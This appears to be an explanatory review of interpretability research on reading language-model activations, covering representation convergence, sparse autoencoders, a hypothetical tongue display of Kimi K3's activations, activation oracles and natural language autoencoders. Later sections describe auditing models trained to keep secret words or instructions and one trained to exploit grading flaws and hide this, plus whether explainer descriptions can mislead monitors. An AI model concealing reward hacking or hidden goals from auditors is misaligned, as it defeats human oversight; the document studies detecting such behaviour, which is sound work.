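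Even with these tiny changes, people chose the version that the networks favoured 52% of the time, which is the score they would get if they detected the pattern on one trial in 25 and guessed on the rest. A network that had not been used to make the pictures chose that version 85.3% of the time. Larger changes had a bigger effect. People's answers also depended on which class the question named, so they weren't just picking the more distorted picture.

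The experiment shows that people and networks share some sensitivity to subtle patterns in photographs. But the 52% result is reliable only across thousands of answers, and it barely helps an individual predict a network's mistakes. A display could amplify such a pattern until people noticed it, but someone would first have to isolate the pattern.

### Do different networks converge?

The strongest case for a shared representation comes from comparing networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on different data, including text and images, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The reasoning is that few representations work well for many tasks, and that larger networks are more likely to find them.

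Huh and colleagues connect this to William Molyneux's 1688 question of whether a person born blind who gained vision could recognise shapes by sight alone. They think the person could not do so immediately but would soon learn to connect the new images with shapes known from touch. If networks and people also shared a representation, people might learn to read a display similarly quickly.

Huh and colleagues compare two networks by checking which inputs each places close together. They take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they find the ten nearest pictures according to a vision network, and for its caption, the ten nearest captions according to a language model. If three of those captions belong to three of those pictures, the score is 0.3. They average the scores over all the pictures. More capable language models generally agreed better with vision networks,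 but the best average was only about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) shows that the test is also easier with few pictures. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may be the few other vehicles. Among millions, the vision network may find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same model of car. When Koepke and colleagues compared the original pictures with 15 million others, the score for one pair of networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between two vision networks stayed stable as the collection grew, so the collection's size alone doesn't explain the fall. Vision and language networks seem to share broad categories but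 not the finer arrangement within them. The trend towards higher scores with more capable language models also levelled off among recent ones.

Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities among a set of inputs, not just the nearest neighbours, but a high score can reflect the models' similar design rather than anything they have learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a score of 0.864 for language models with random weights and only 0.612 for trained ones. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected such measures for chance. According to Koepke and colleagues, this removed most of the evidence for overall convergence but left the agreement about near neighbours.

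*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) nevertheless calls the evidence that networks converge overwhelming, but acknowledges that nobody agrees on what they converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) is more sceptical and calls for researchers to examine how a system uses its representations in tasks. That would be more informative for interpretability, because two networks can place the same pictures close together and still use different properties to classify them.

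### Translating one network's embeddings into another's

Text models provide better evidence of shared structure. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a translator to convert one text model's embeddings into another's, using a million passages for each model with no passage in common. They train it to produce embeddings that are hard to tell apart from real ones, return nearly to their starting point when translated back, and keep their similarities to one another.

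For each translated embedding, Jha and colleagues checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates was the correct one. On text similar to the training passages, it was correct in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. The translator learned without matched pairs of embeddings, so the two models must arrange such texts in very similar ways. On medical records, however, accuracy fell to 1% for one pair of models. Training was also unstable, and the researchers used the best of several attempts.

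A translator of this kind could convert a new model's embeddings into ones that the user of a sensory display had already learned to interpret. But it would convey only what the two models have in common, and a researcher may be most interested in how the new one differs. The results also don't show that people arrange texts as the models do.

### Prompts that ask a text model to see or hear

How a language model represents a sentence also depends on its instructions. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, gave picture captions to models trained only on text and asked them to imagine seeing or hearing the scene. They then averaged each model's activations over the text it generated. A "see" prompt made the resulting representations more similar to a vision network's and less similar to an audio network's, while a "hear" prompt had the opposite effect.

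Without the "see" prompt, the neighbours of a caption about nasi goreng, a fried rice dish, included a kind of lizard and a cultural centre. With the prompt, the model wrote about rice, omelette and sauce, and the neighbours were other foods. The prompt didn't have this effect on the caption's activations before the model began writing. Removing sensory words from the text reduced the similarity, but so did adding random visual words, so the descriptions had to fit the scene.

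Text-only models evidently encode a lot about how things look and sound. The neighbour score can't show that they perceive anything, because it would also rise if the model simply wrote more relevant descriptions. The practical benefit was modest. The score on questions about pictures, which the model received only as captions, rose from 64.78 to 67.14. The same caption can produce different activations under different prompts, so someone learning to read a display of those activations would need to know which prompt the model had been given.

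### Agreement with human judgements

Researchers often compare networks with people directly by using the odd-one-out task, which involves picking the object that fits least well from a set of three. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues that analysed 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects by people and two AI models. The researchers summarised each group's choices with 66 dimensions. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related". The models' arrangement of objects closely matched that of people, and also matched activity in brain areas that respond to particular categories.

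This is good evidence that the models judge similarity much as people do. But the dimensions come from the models' answers, not from the activations of any layer, so a display connected to a layer might not show them. The same applies to *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), which collected 35,000 judgements from each of 77 language models. It also found that a model's similarity to people does not always match its performance on standard tests.

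Some studies adjust a network's internal representation to predict human choices better. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) finds that this adjustment makes quite different networks resemble one another. A good fit may therefore reflect the human data used for the adjustment more than the original network. A display based on the adjusted representation would probably be easier to learn, but would be less faithful to the network.

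Even an unadjusted distance between two points leaves out part of human judgement, because it is the same in both directions and doesn't change with the other objects present. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) notes that people's similarity judgements depend on context and can be asymmetric, so people may find A more similar to B than B is to A.

Odd-one-out tests and neighbour scores normally use ordinary objects, photographs or text, so they can miss cases where a network recognises something that people do not. A network could match people's judgements of all 1,854 objects and still respond to some static as it does to a dog. Comparisons with brain activity can miss this too. After correcting for multiple tests, Feather and colleagues found no significant relationship between how well a network predicted brain responses and how well people recognised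 its metamers.

Agreement about broad categories may still help people understand a network. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision networks and found that the more capable ones were not easier for people to interpret. Interpretability was strongly related to how well a network matched people's judgements of broad similarity, but not significantly related to whether it relied on the parts of a picture that people look at. Six networks are too few to be sure, but if the result holds, designers who want a network whose activations people can learn should check whether it groups objects as people do before they check its accuracy.

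## A language model's activations on a sensory display

Even if a network's representations closely match ours, a person still needs some way to perceive them. Suppose someone connected a large language model to a tongue display with a 20 × 20 grid of electrodes. Nobody is known to have tested such a design, so the conclusions here are inferred from evidence about its parts.

Kimi K3 is a suitable model because its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, has published its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can record its activations. SemiAnalysis, a firm that compares AI models and hardware, dates the model's release to 27 July 2026. Moonshot AI's documentation, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers and a width of 7,168, so each layer passes on 7,168 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). That makes 666,624 numbers across all the layers. One layer's numbers would fill 18 displays of 400 points,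 and the whole model's would fill nearly 1,700.

The design would work like this:

1. K3 processes a text, and software records the 7,168 numbers that leave one middle layer for each token.
2. A fixed code turns these numbers into 400 strengths of current.
3. The user feels the pattern for as long as they like before moving on to the next token.
4. The user says what the pattern means and finds out whether that was right.

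The list of numbers passed between layers is a better source for the display than the units inside the layers. All but one of K3's layers contain 896 sub-networks ("experts") and select only 16 of them for each token. An electrode connected to a unit inside one expert would be inactive most of the time.

### Units in no fixed order

The code for a camera image can simply leave every point in its place, but the units of a layer have no places. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) expresses this as an equation:

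Σ a_π(j) σ(w_π(j) · x + b_π(j)) = Σ a_j σ(w_j · x + b_j)

Here w_j and b_j are the weights and constant that produce unit j's activation, a_j contains the weights that the next layer applies to that activation, and π is any renumbering of the units. Both sides add the same terms in a different order, so the output is the same. *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) credits Hecht-Nielsen with this observation in 1990.

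If units 1 and 3 in the two-pixel toy network swapped positions, picture A would produce (0.1, 0, 0.7) instead of (0.7, 0, 0.1), and the output, now unit 3 minus unit 2, would still be 0.7. The list that K3 passes between layers can be reordered in the same way, provided that every layer uses the new order.

Even the strength of an activation is partly arbitrary. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and constant by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activation ten times larger without changing the network's output. A designer can correct for this by measuring each unit's usual range, but can't measure the correct order of the units because no order is correct.

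If a BrainPort's 400 electrodes were rewired at random and the new wiring stayed fixed, the device would deliver the same information, but the outline of a mug would become scattered points. A user might still learn to use it, because the signal would still contain evidence of the original layout. Neighbouring points in the image usually have similar brightness, and when the user turns the camera, an edge reaches one point just before the next.

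The nineteenth-century philosopher Hermann Lotze suggested that movement teaches us the layout of our own skin in this way. *Scrambling the skin* (Seizova-Cajic, Ludvigsson and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on 20 adults with six vibrators along the forearm. For about 26 minutes in total, movement up the arm reached the fourth point before the third, as if two patches of skin had changed places. People then became worse at judging the direction of movement between those two points. Their perception would have reversed if they had fully relearned the layout, but it did not, and Seizova-Cajic and colleagues note that adaptation to the speed of the movement could also explain the result. The experiment swapped only two points, whereas a scrambled tongue display would require people to relearn 400.

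In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, a monkey learned to control a machine through a decoder that researchers had shuffled and then kept fixed. The decoder translated the activity of 41 neurons into movement. From the third day to the eighth, 94% of the monkey's attempts to reach a target succeeded. But the monkey could change its neurons' activity to suit the decoder, whereas the user of a display can only change how they interpret it.

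These results suggest that people might slowly learn a scrambled picture. A layer's units are a harder case because they have no original layout to recover. People cope with unfamiliar layouts when neighbouring points stay together, as they did in the swapped version of the vOICe. Kucinkas and colleagues report that on the first attempt during learning, people were right 84% of the time with the swapped code and 90% with the usual one, compared with 72% when each image had a single arbitrary tone.

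Researchers can also train a model to have a layout. *TopoLM* (2024) arranges a language model's units on a two-dimensional grid and adds a training loss term that encourages neighbouring units to respond similarly. *TopoNets* (2025) describes vision and language models of this kind, and *Topoformer* (2025) reports that such a layout does not significantly reduce a language model's performance. If a display showed such a model's activations, confusing neighbouring electrodes would usually be a small mistake. But a flat grid can preserve only some of the similarities among thousands of units, and the user would be learning about the specially trained model rather than K3.

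### Several features in one unit

Even on an ordered display, each electrode would present a mixture if the model stores more features than it has units, as overlapping directions. This idea is called the superposition hypothesis. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write a list of activations x as

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where the f are the features' directions and the a are their strengths, nearly all of which are zero for any given input.

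A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these strengths:

1. An encoder forms weighted sums of the activations, adds a constant to each, and typically replaces negative results with zero. This gives a strength z for every feature in its dictionary.
2. A decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds everything up to rebuild the activations, giving x̂.
3. Training reduces ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first part is the error in rebuilding the activations and the second is the sum of the strengths, so the network learns to use few features at a time. λ sets the balance between the two.

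Levine's example shows when this works. Two units encode five features, whose directions are 72 degrees apart. Suppose the encoder measures the activations along each of the five directions, subtracts 0.31 and sets negative results to zero.

| Features active at strength 1 | Activations of the two units | Encoder's strengths for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1.31, 0.95) | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
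| 1 and 3 | (0.19, 0.59) | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first two cases the encoder finds the right features. In the third it misses both active features and outputs feature 2, which lies between them, so a user would feel a feature that wasn't active. With 7,168 units the directions can be much closer to perpendicular, so the overlaps are smaller, but thousands of features share the space.

Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Yet three of the designs found only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common, which seriously limits their use for detecting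 rare behaviour.

Nobody knows the true features in a real language model's activations, so the researchers compared trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or triggers they had kept at or near random values.

| Test | Trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How easily the features can be interpreted | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Whether single features match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
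| Precise changes to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores show that passing the usual tests isn't enough to establish that an autoencoder has found a model's own features. Trained features could still be meaningful. In one of the partly random versions, the directions could turn by up to 37 degrees from their starting points, enough to allow a good deal of learning.

The dictionary can also change from one training run to the next. Korznikov and colleagues list sensitivity to the random starting point among the known problems, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that similar behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. A display's designer would therefore have to choose one autoencoder and keep it, which would give the user a stable code but perhaps not the best description of the model.

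### Fifty features at ten bits per second

Suppose a sparse autoencoder for K3 has a dictionary of 16,384 features, and 50 of them are active for one token. This is a small dictionary for such a wide model. The number of possible sets of 50 determines how much information it takes to name the set:

log₂ [16,384! / (50! × 16,334!)] ≈ 700 − 214 = 486 bits

Identifying one of 16,384 features takes 14 bits, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384. Listing 50 of them in order therefore takes about 700 bits. The order doesn't matter, so we can subtract the roughly 214 bits that specify one of the 50! possible orders, which leaves about 486.

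Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour proceeds at about 10 bits per second. At that rate, the 486 bits needed to name the 50 features would take about 49 seconds for one token at one layer, and about 16 minutes for a 20-token sentence. With 32 features per unit, the ratio Korznikov and colleagues used, the dictionary would have 229,376 entries and one token would take about 68 seconds.

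The calculation treats all sets of 50 features as equally likely. If some features usually occur together, the set contains less information, just as English text contains only about one bit per letter because many letters are predictable. But the calculation also leaves out each feature's strength. Four levels of strength would add two bits per feature, or 100 bits in all.

The display would be too small if its 400 points could only be on or off, since it could then carry at most 400 bits in one pattern. Varying the current could allow more, but there would still be about 41 features for every point. Features would have to share points, which would recreate the problem the autoencoder was supposed to solve. For example, if each feature had its own pair of points, 50 features could activate up to 100 points, and the user couldn't tell which ones belonged together.

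Zheng and Meister base their estimate on many activities. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten letters a second, which at about one bit per letter is about 10 bits per second. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded inspected a cube for 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the rate was 11.8 bits per second. Some of their figures are higher, such as 28–45 for reading and 30–50 for recognising objects, so "about 10" is an order of magnitude rather than a strict limit.

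Rates for touch are similar or lower. *Methodology for Maximizing Information Transmission of Haptic Devices* (Tan, Choi and colleagues, 2020) collects the rates for touch in the table below.

| Activity | Bits per second | Time for 486 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and Meister's general estimate | 10 | 49 seconds |
| Reading English by sight | 28–45 | 11–17 seconds |
| Following speech with a hand on the speaker's face | 12 | 40 seconds |
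| Reading print as vibration on a fingertip (the Optacon) | 5.3–13.3 | 37–92 seconds |
| Vibratese, a code of 45 vibrating symbols | 5.1 | 95 seconds |
| Morse code as electrical pulses on the skin | 1.3 | Over 6 minutes |
| Highest published upper limit for touch | 56 | 9 seconds |

The table mixes different ways of counting bits. Tan and colleagues assume 8 bits per word for the Optacon, while Zheng and Meister's method gives about 5, which would reduce the best Optacon rate to about 8 bits per second. Even the most optimistic figure is far below a normal reading pace. *Optimum Information Transfer Rates for Communication through Haptic and Other Sensory Modalities* (Tan, Reed and Durlach, 2010) concluded that the highest rate people reach depends on how well they know the signals, so practice would help.

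### Why the senses take in so much more

The eye receives far more than 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister calculate that one colour-sensitive cell can transmit about 270 bits per second, and that the 6 million in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. The optic nerve carries perhaps 100 million. The 10 bits per second is a different measure, for behaviour, which Jiang (2026) describes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* as how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person can remove per second. Pressing a key harder doesn't change the text, so it adds nothing to a typist's rate.

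A user would therefore need the 49 seconds only to identify the whole set of features. Sorting a token into one of 16 familiar kinds takes 4 bits, or 0.4 seconds at the same rate. We recognise a face without listing its parts, and a practised user might similarly recognise "computer code" or "a quotation" from the whole pattern.

This would require the brain to reduce the pattern before the user thinks about it, and the circuits that do this are adapted to ordinary signals. According to Zheng and Meister, the retina can repeat the same types of cell and circuit everywhere because natural images have much the same statistics in every part. Randomly placed features would have few regularities for such circuits to use. Zheng and Meister also argue that later stages of thought handle one thing at a time, so a user could not consider 50 separate features in parallel. Arranging the units well might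 therefore let the user take in more information at once.

Researchers disagree about how firm the limit is. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information*, 2025). Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get around the limit on conscious thought. If Sauerbrei is right, users of a display could perhaps respond to more than they can report, as people do when keeping their balance, but an auditor usually has to report what they found.

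### Steering as a substitute for moving the camera

The user of K3's display also needs to find out whether a reading was right. Software could check several kinds of answer:

- **What the text is about.** This is easy to check, but the user could learn it faster by reading the text.
- **Which features are active.** The software can compare the answer with the autoencoder's output. This would teach the code, along with any mistakes the autoencoder makes.
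- **What the model will do next.** K3's actual output provides the answer, so this comes closest to testing whether the user has learned about the model.

People in the dental chair learned fastest when they were corrected and could control the camera. A user of K3 could have similar control by changing the prompt, for example replacing one word and feeling what changes. However, a single "not" might alter many features at once, and in different ways in every sentence.

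Steering offers finer control. The user chooses a direction d, and the software adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model is running:

x′ = x + αd

K3 then continues from x′, and the user can increase α gradually, like turning a zoom lever. In the toy network, d could be the left-right contrast direction (1, −1, 0). Picture A's activations are (0.7, 0, 0.1), and an α of −0.5 changes them to (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), so the output falls from 0.7 to −0.3. The output changes by twice the change in α. In K3, dozens of later layers process the change, so the effect may be much less regular.

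A display of the layer where the user adds the direction would mostly show the user's own change. It would be more informative to display a later layer and ask the user to predict how K3's output will change. The user could then check each prediction against the new output. With enough examples, the user might learn how one part of the computation affects another.

A correct prediction would show that the user knows the effect of pushing the activations in that direction, but not that K3 normally uses the direction as a feature, because Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders did as well as trained ones at making precise changes. Strong steering could also produce activations that never occur in ordinary use. The user might then learn to predict the steered model without understanding the unsteered one much better.

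### Learning a new code for every model

Learning to recognise words or sentences by touch can take several months, according to *Spectral peak picking improves tactile speech perception*. Moonshot's K3 model already had a successor, K3.1 Pro, little more than four months after its release. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* shows that K3.1 Pro has the same number of layers as K3, but 24 of them use a different method of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. These layers select up to 2,048 positions, instead of drawing on all of the earlier text as they can in K3.

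The old display could therefore probably be connected to the new model, but its patterns might mean something else. If Moonshot continued training from K3's weights, many directions may have kept their meaning. If it started again from random weights, the order of the units would be unrelated to the old one. The experiment with the shuffled decoder suggests that this would be a serious problem, since its researchers concluded that a stable decoder was crucial for the monkey's brain to develop a stable pattern of control.

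A translator like the one Jha and colleagues built for text embeddings might let the user apply part of their skill to a new model, but not to whatever was new in it. K3's weights are public, so a researcher could instead keep studying K3 for years and might learn something general about language models. An auditor who has to judge each new release could not do that.

### A Geiger counter for a few features

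The best way to address these difficulties is to display much less. A Geiger counter turns radiation into clicks without showing the state of every atom nearby. A device for K3 could click whenever a chosen direction became strongly active, such as one whose activity tends to precede false answers. A single signal needs no layout, takes minutes to learn and lets the user keep reading the text.

A user could also manage several signals at once. Tan and colleagues' survey found that people could identify the equivalent of about eight vibration patterns on the arm and 18 on the torso without error. Four on-off signals have 16 combinations, or 4 bits, so at 10 bits per second a user could in principle follow two or three tokens a second. Using only a few signals fits Winters and colleagues' advice to keep only a few dimensions of a sound prominent.

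For a new model, engineers could find the corresponding direction and connect it to the same click. Most of the learning would then happen in the software, and the user could keep relying on the skill they already had. Engineers would still need to test the direction on examples with known answers, just as they would check a Geiger counter against a known radiation source.

False alarms would be a problem if the behaviour is rare. Suppose it occurs at one token in 10,000, and the detector always catches it but also clicks at 1% of other tokens. The user would then hear about 100 false clicks for every true one. Sparse autoencoders may not provide a detector for such a rare behaviour, since they tend to miss rare features.

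The more fundamental limitation is that someone has to choose which features the device detects. It can't alert the user to a feature nobody has identified, and the main reason to give people the full pattern was the hope that they would notice such features. A partial exception would be a device that clicks when activations are unlike any the model normally produces. The click could draw attention to something unexpected, but the user would have to investigate it by other means.

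Zheng and Meister make a related argument about blindness. They point out that patients with retinal implants, which are meant to deliver raw images, remain legally blind. They suggest instead having a computer identify the important objects and people in a scene and describe them aloud, since a person can use only a few bits per second. For K3, the equivalent would be a system that interprets the activations and gives the user a description in words.

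## A second model that puts activations into words

Since 2024, researchers have trained activation explainers, which are models that put another model's activations into words. The explainer learns to interpret the activations, so the person only has to read its output. Some explainers answer questions about an activation, and others describe it without being given a question.

### From an activation to a question to an answer

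In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a language model on activations paired with questions and answers, much as developers train other models on pictures paired with questions. Nobody can look up what an activation means, so they used hidden instructions to establish the right answers. A conversation might begin by telling the assistant to talk like a pirate, and the question might be what tone the assistant uses. In some examples, the activations come only from the text after the instruction, so the fine-tuned model has to find traces of the instruction in them.

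In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained explainers on a wider mix of about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. They also added a task that needs no labels, in which the explainer predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the text that produced the activations.

They tested these "oracles" on models that other researchers had trained to play the game Taboo, in which the model hints at a secret word without ever using it. For one model the word was "tree":

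1. A researcher gives the model a prompt that doesn't contain the word and records the activations v at the token that opens its reply.
2. The researcher writes a question about the secret word for the oracle and includes a placeholder token where the activations belong.
3. After the oracle's second layer, software rescales v to the length of the oracle's own activations h at the placeholder, and adds the two: h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.
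4. The oracle answers "tree".

The third step discards the strength of the activations. Suppose h is (0, 3, 4), which has length 5, and v is the toy network's response to picture A, (0.7, 0, 0.1). Rescaling v to length 5 gives (4.95, 0, 0.71), and adding this to h gives h′ = (4.95, 3, 4.71). A picture that produced activations half as strong, (0.35, 0, 0.05), would give the same h′, although the toy network's output would be 0.35 instead of 0.7. A tongue display could preserve this difference by using a weaker current for the second picture.

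| Task | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Name the secret word in Taboo | 21% | 4%, best earlier method using activations |
| Find a secret instruction that the model follows | 59% | 52%, best earlier method using activations |
| Describe what fine-tuning changed in a model | 2 out of 5 points | 2 out of 5 points, earlier method using activations |
| State learned facts about invented people | About 14% | About 5%, same model without oracle training |

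The oracle did five times better at Taboo than the best earlier method, but it was wrong about four times out of five. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, it did worse than methods that need no activations, such as having the model continue a sentence like "The secret is". Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess, because they aren't trained to express uncertainty.

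### Checking a description by rebuilding the activation

Question-answering explainers can only train on examples whose answers researchers know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this limit by using two models. A verbaliser turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. The team, mostly at Anthropic, trained them as follows:

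1. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarised what a language model would have to keep track of in order to continue them.
2. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse.
3. The verbaliser then wrote its own descriptions of new activations, and the reconstructor tried to rebuild the activations from them.
4. Training adjusted the reconstructor to reduce its error and rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that led to small errors. A penalty kept the verbaliser's wording close to its original style.

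The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − E/V, where E is the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, and V is the average squared distance between the originals and their mean. A system that always returned the mean would score 0. The autoencoders scored 0.3–0.4 after the second step and 0.6–0.8 at the end.

The toy network shows what a high score can hide. Suppose an autoencoder uses only two descriptions:

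| Picture | Activations | Description | Rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.7, 0, 0.1) | The left side is brighter | (0.6, 0, 0.1) |
| B | (0.5, 0, 0.1) | The left side is brighter | (0.6, 0, 0.1) |
| C | (0, 0.7, 0.1) | The right side is brighter | (0, 0.7, 0.1) |

The squared errors add up to 0.02, and the squared distances from the mean add up to about 0.587. The score is therefore about 0.97, even though the descriptions don't distinguish A from B.

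Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The verbaliser's description of the activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit, and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers then replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and steered the model with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the model mostly rhymed with "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time.

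This experiment connects the description to the model's behaviour, but adding "mouse" to the activations might just make the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, and the resulting change to the activations made the model choose odd numbers more often. This is better evidence because the edit didn't name the answer. However, the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

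The descriptions have also led auditors to facts they could confirm. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations mentioned the language well before the model wrote in it, which made the auditors suspect faulty training data. They later found training examples that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that auditors now commonly use the method on new models.

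### Right answers that don't come from the activation

An explainer can also answer correctly without learning anything from the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* with simple factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. An explainer trained by the LatentQA method averaged 64% on activations from the language model Llama 3, but Llama 3 also averaged 64% when it received only the text and the question. With another model, Ministral, the text alone scored higher, 68% compared with 61%.

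The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 on facts about invented people, so only the fine-tuned model's activations could contain the answers. They gave the fine-tuned model a person's name and asked the explainer which country that person came from.

| Facts that the fine-tuned model had learned | Explainer's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Countries that fit the names | 72% |
| Countries shuffled among the people | 3% |
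| Invented countries | 0% |

The explainer seems to have guessed the country from the name. Li and colleagues also reversed the experiment, training the explainer on invented facts that the other model had never encountered. The explainer then gave answers that matched these facts 12–45% of the time, depending on the question, although the other model's activations couldn't contain them.

Karvonen and colleagues responded by testing their more broadly trained oracles on shuffled facts. The oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, so they do get some information from the activations. But the open models answered more than 80% correctly when the researchers asked them directly, so an oracle would be worth using only if a model were likely to withhold the answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still describes guessing from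 reconstructed text as a serious obstacle to evaluation, and proposes training on activations from several layers and positions.

A question can also make it easier for an oracle to invent an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their own oracles why a model had answered a query about bypassing electronic locks as it did. The oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names. They argue that a description written without a question is stronger evidence, because the explainer gets no hint of what the researcher expects to find.

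However, an autoencoder can also draw on its own knowledge. In one of the Anthropic team's tests, an AI agent investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in its grading system and to hide this. With an autoencoder, the agent could discover the cause without seeing the training data, which sparse autoencoders had not reliably allowed. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the investigated model, so it already contained what that model had learned about the flaws. The agent's success is useful for an audit, since the knowledge came from the investigated model either way, but it is weaker evidence that the activations being described contained this knowledge.

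Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model encodes but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 ways they phrased each question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The descriptions apparently made explicit some information that Qwen could not otherwise use. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model would not have needed the descriptions for these tasks.

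### Descriptions that rebuild well and mislead

In the toy example, suppose the verbaliser swapped "left" and "right" in every description, and the reconstructor learned the same swap. The rebuilt activations and the score of 0.97 would stay the same, but every description would be false. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that, in general, no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand the words the way the two models use them.

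A complete swap is unlikely in practice because training starts from ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so it doesn't seem to depend on the particular wording. Descriptions in ordinary English can still be false, however. Denamganaï cites an autoencoder whose training other researchers deliberately started with implausible claims. It rebuilt activations nearly as well as the standard version, although judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

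Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstructor may use only part of a description. A description might link an activation to words like "sorry" and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the mention of "sorry" alone. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might then barely change the score. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by altering the activation and observing the model's replies.

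The Anthropic team found that verbalisers' descriptions often contain false claims about the input text, and that the rate of false claims stays roughly the same during training. One description of a text about Korean historical records included a source that the text didn't mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The team therefore recommends reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming any hypothesis by another method.

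Researchers also tried using the reconstructor to detect errors. Deleting a true claim usually made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too inconsistent to be useful for judging individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) audited 1,517 claims by reversing them one at a time and measuring the effect on the reconstruction. It warns that a claim can affect the reconstructor without affecting the model in the same way.

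Denamganaï measured how much the descriptions help a reader reject a false account. For each of nearly 100 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts and up to eight fluent variants of each, with one or two details changed. Another language model acted as the judge, standing in for a human reader, and tried to pick out the true account. Because the wording of the accounts can give away the answer, he first measured how well the judge did with descriptions from the wrong conversation. If it scores 0.56 with those and 0.615 with the right descriptions, it has gained 0.055 out of a possible 0.44, or about 12%.

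| What the judge read | Gain |
|---|---|
| Transcript of the conversation | 92–100% |
| Autoencoder's description, Gemma-3-12B | About 25% |
| Activation oracle's answer, Gemma-3-12B | 19% |
| Autoencoder's description, Qwen2.5-7B | 12% |

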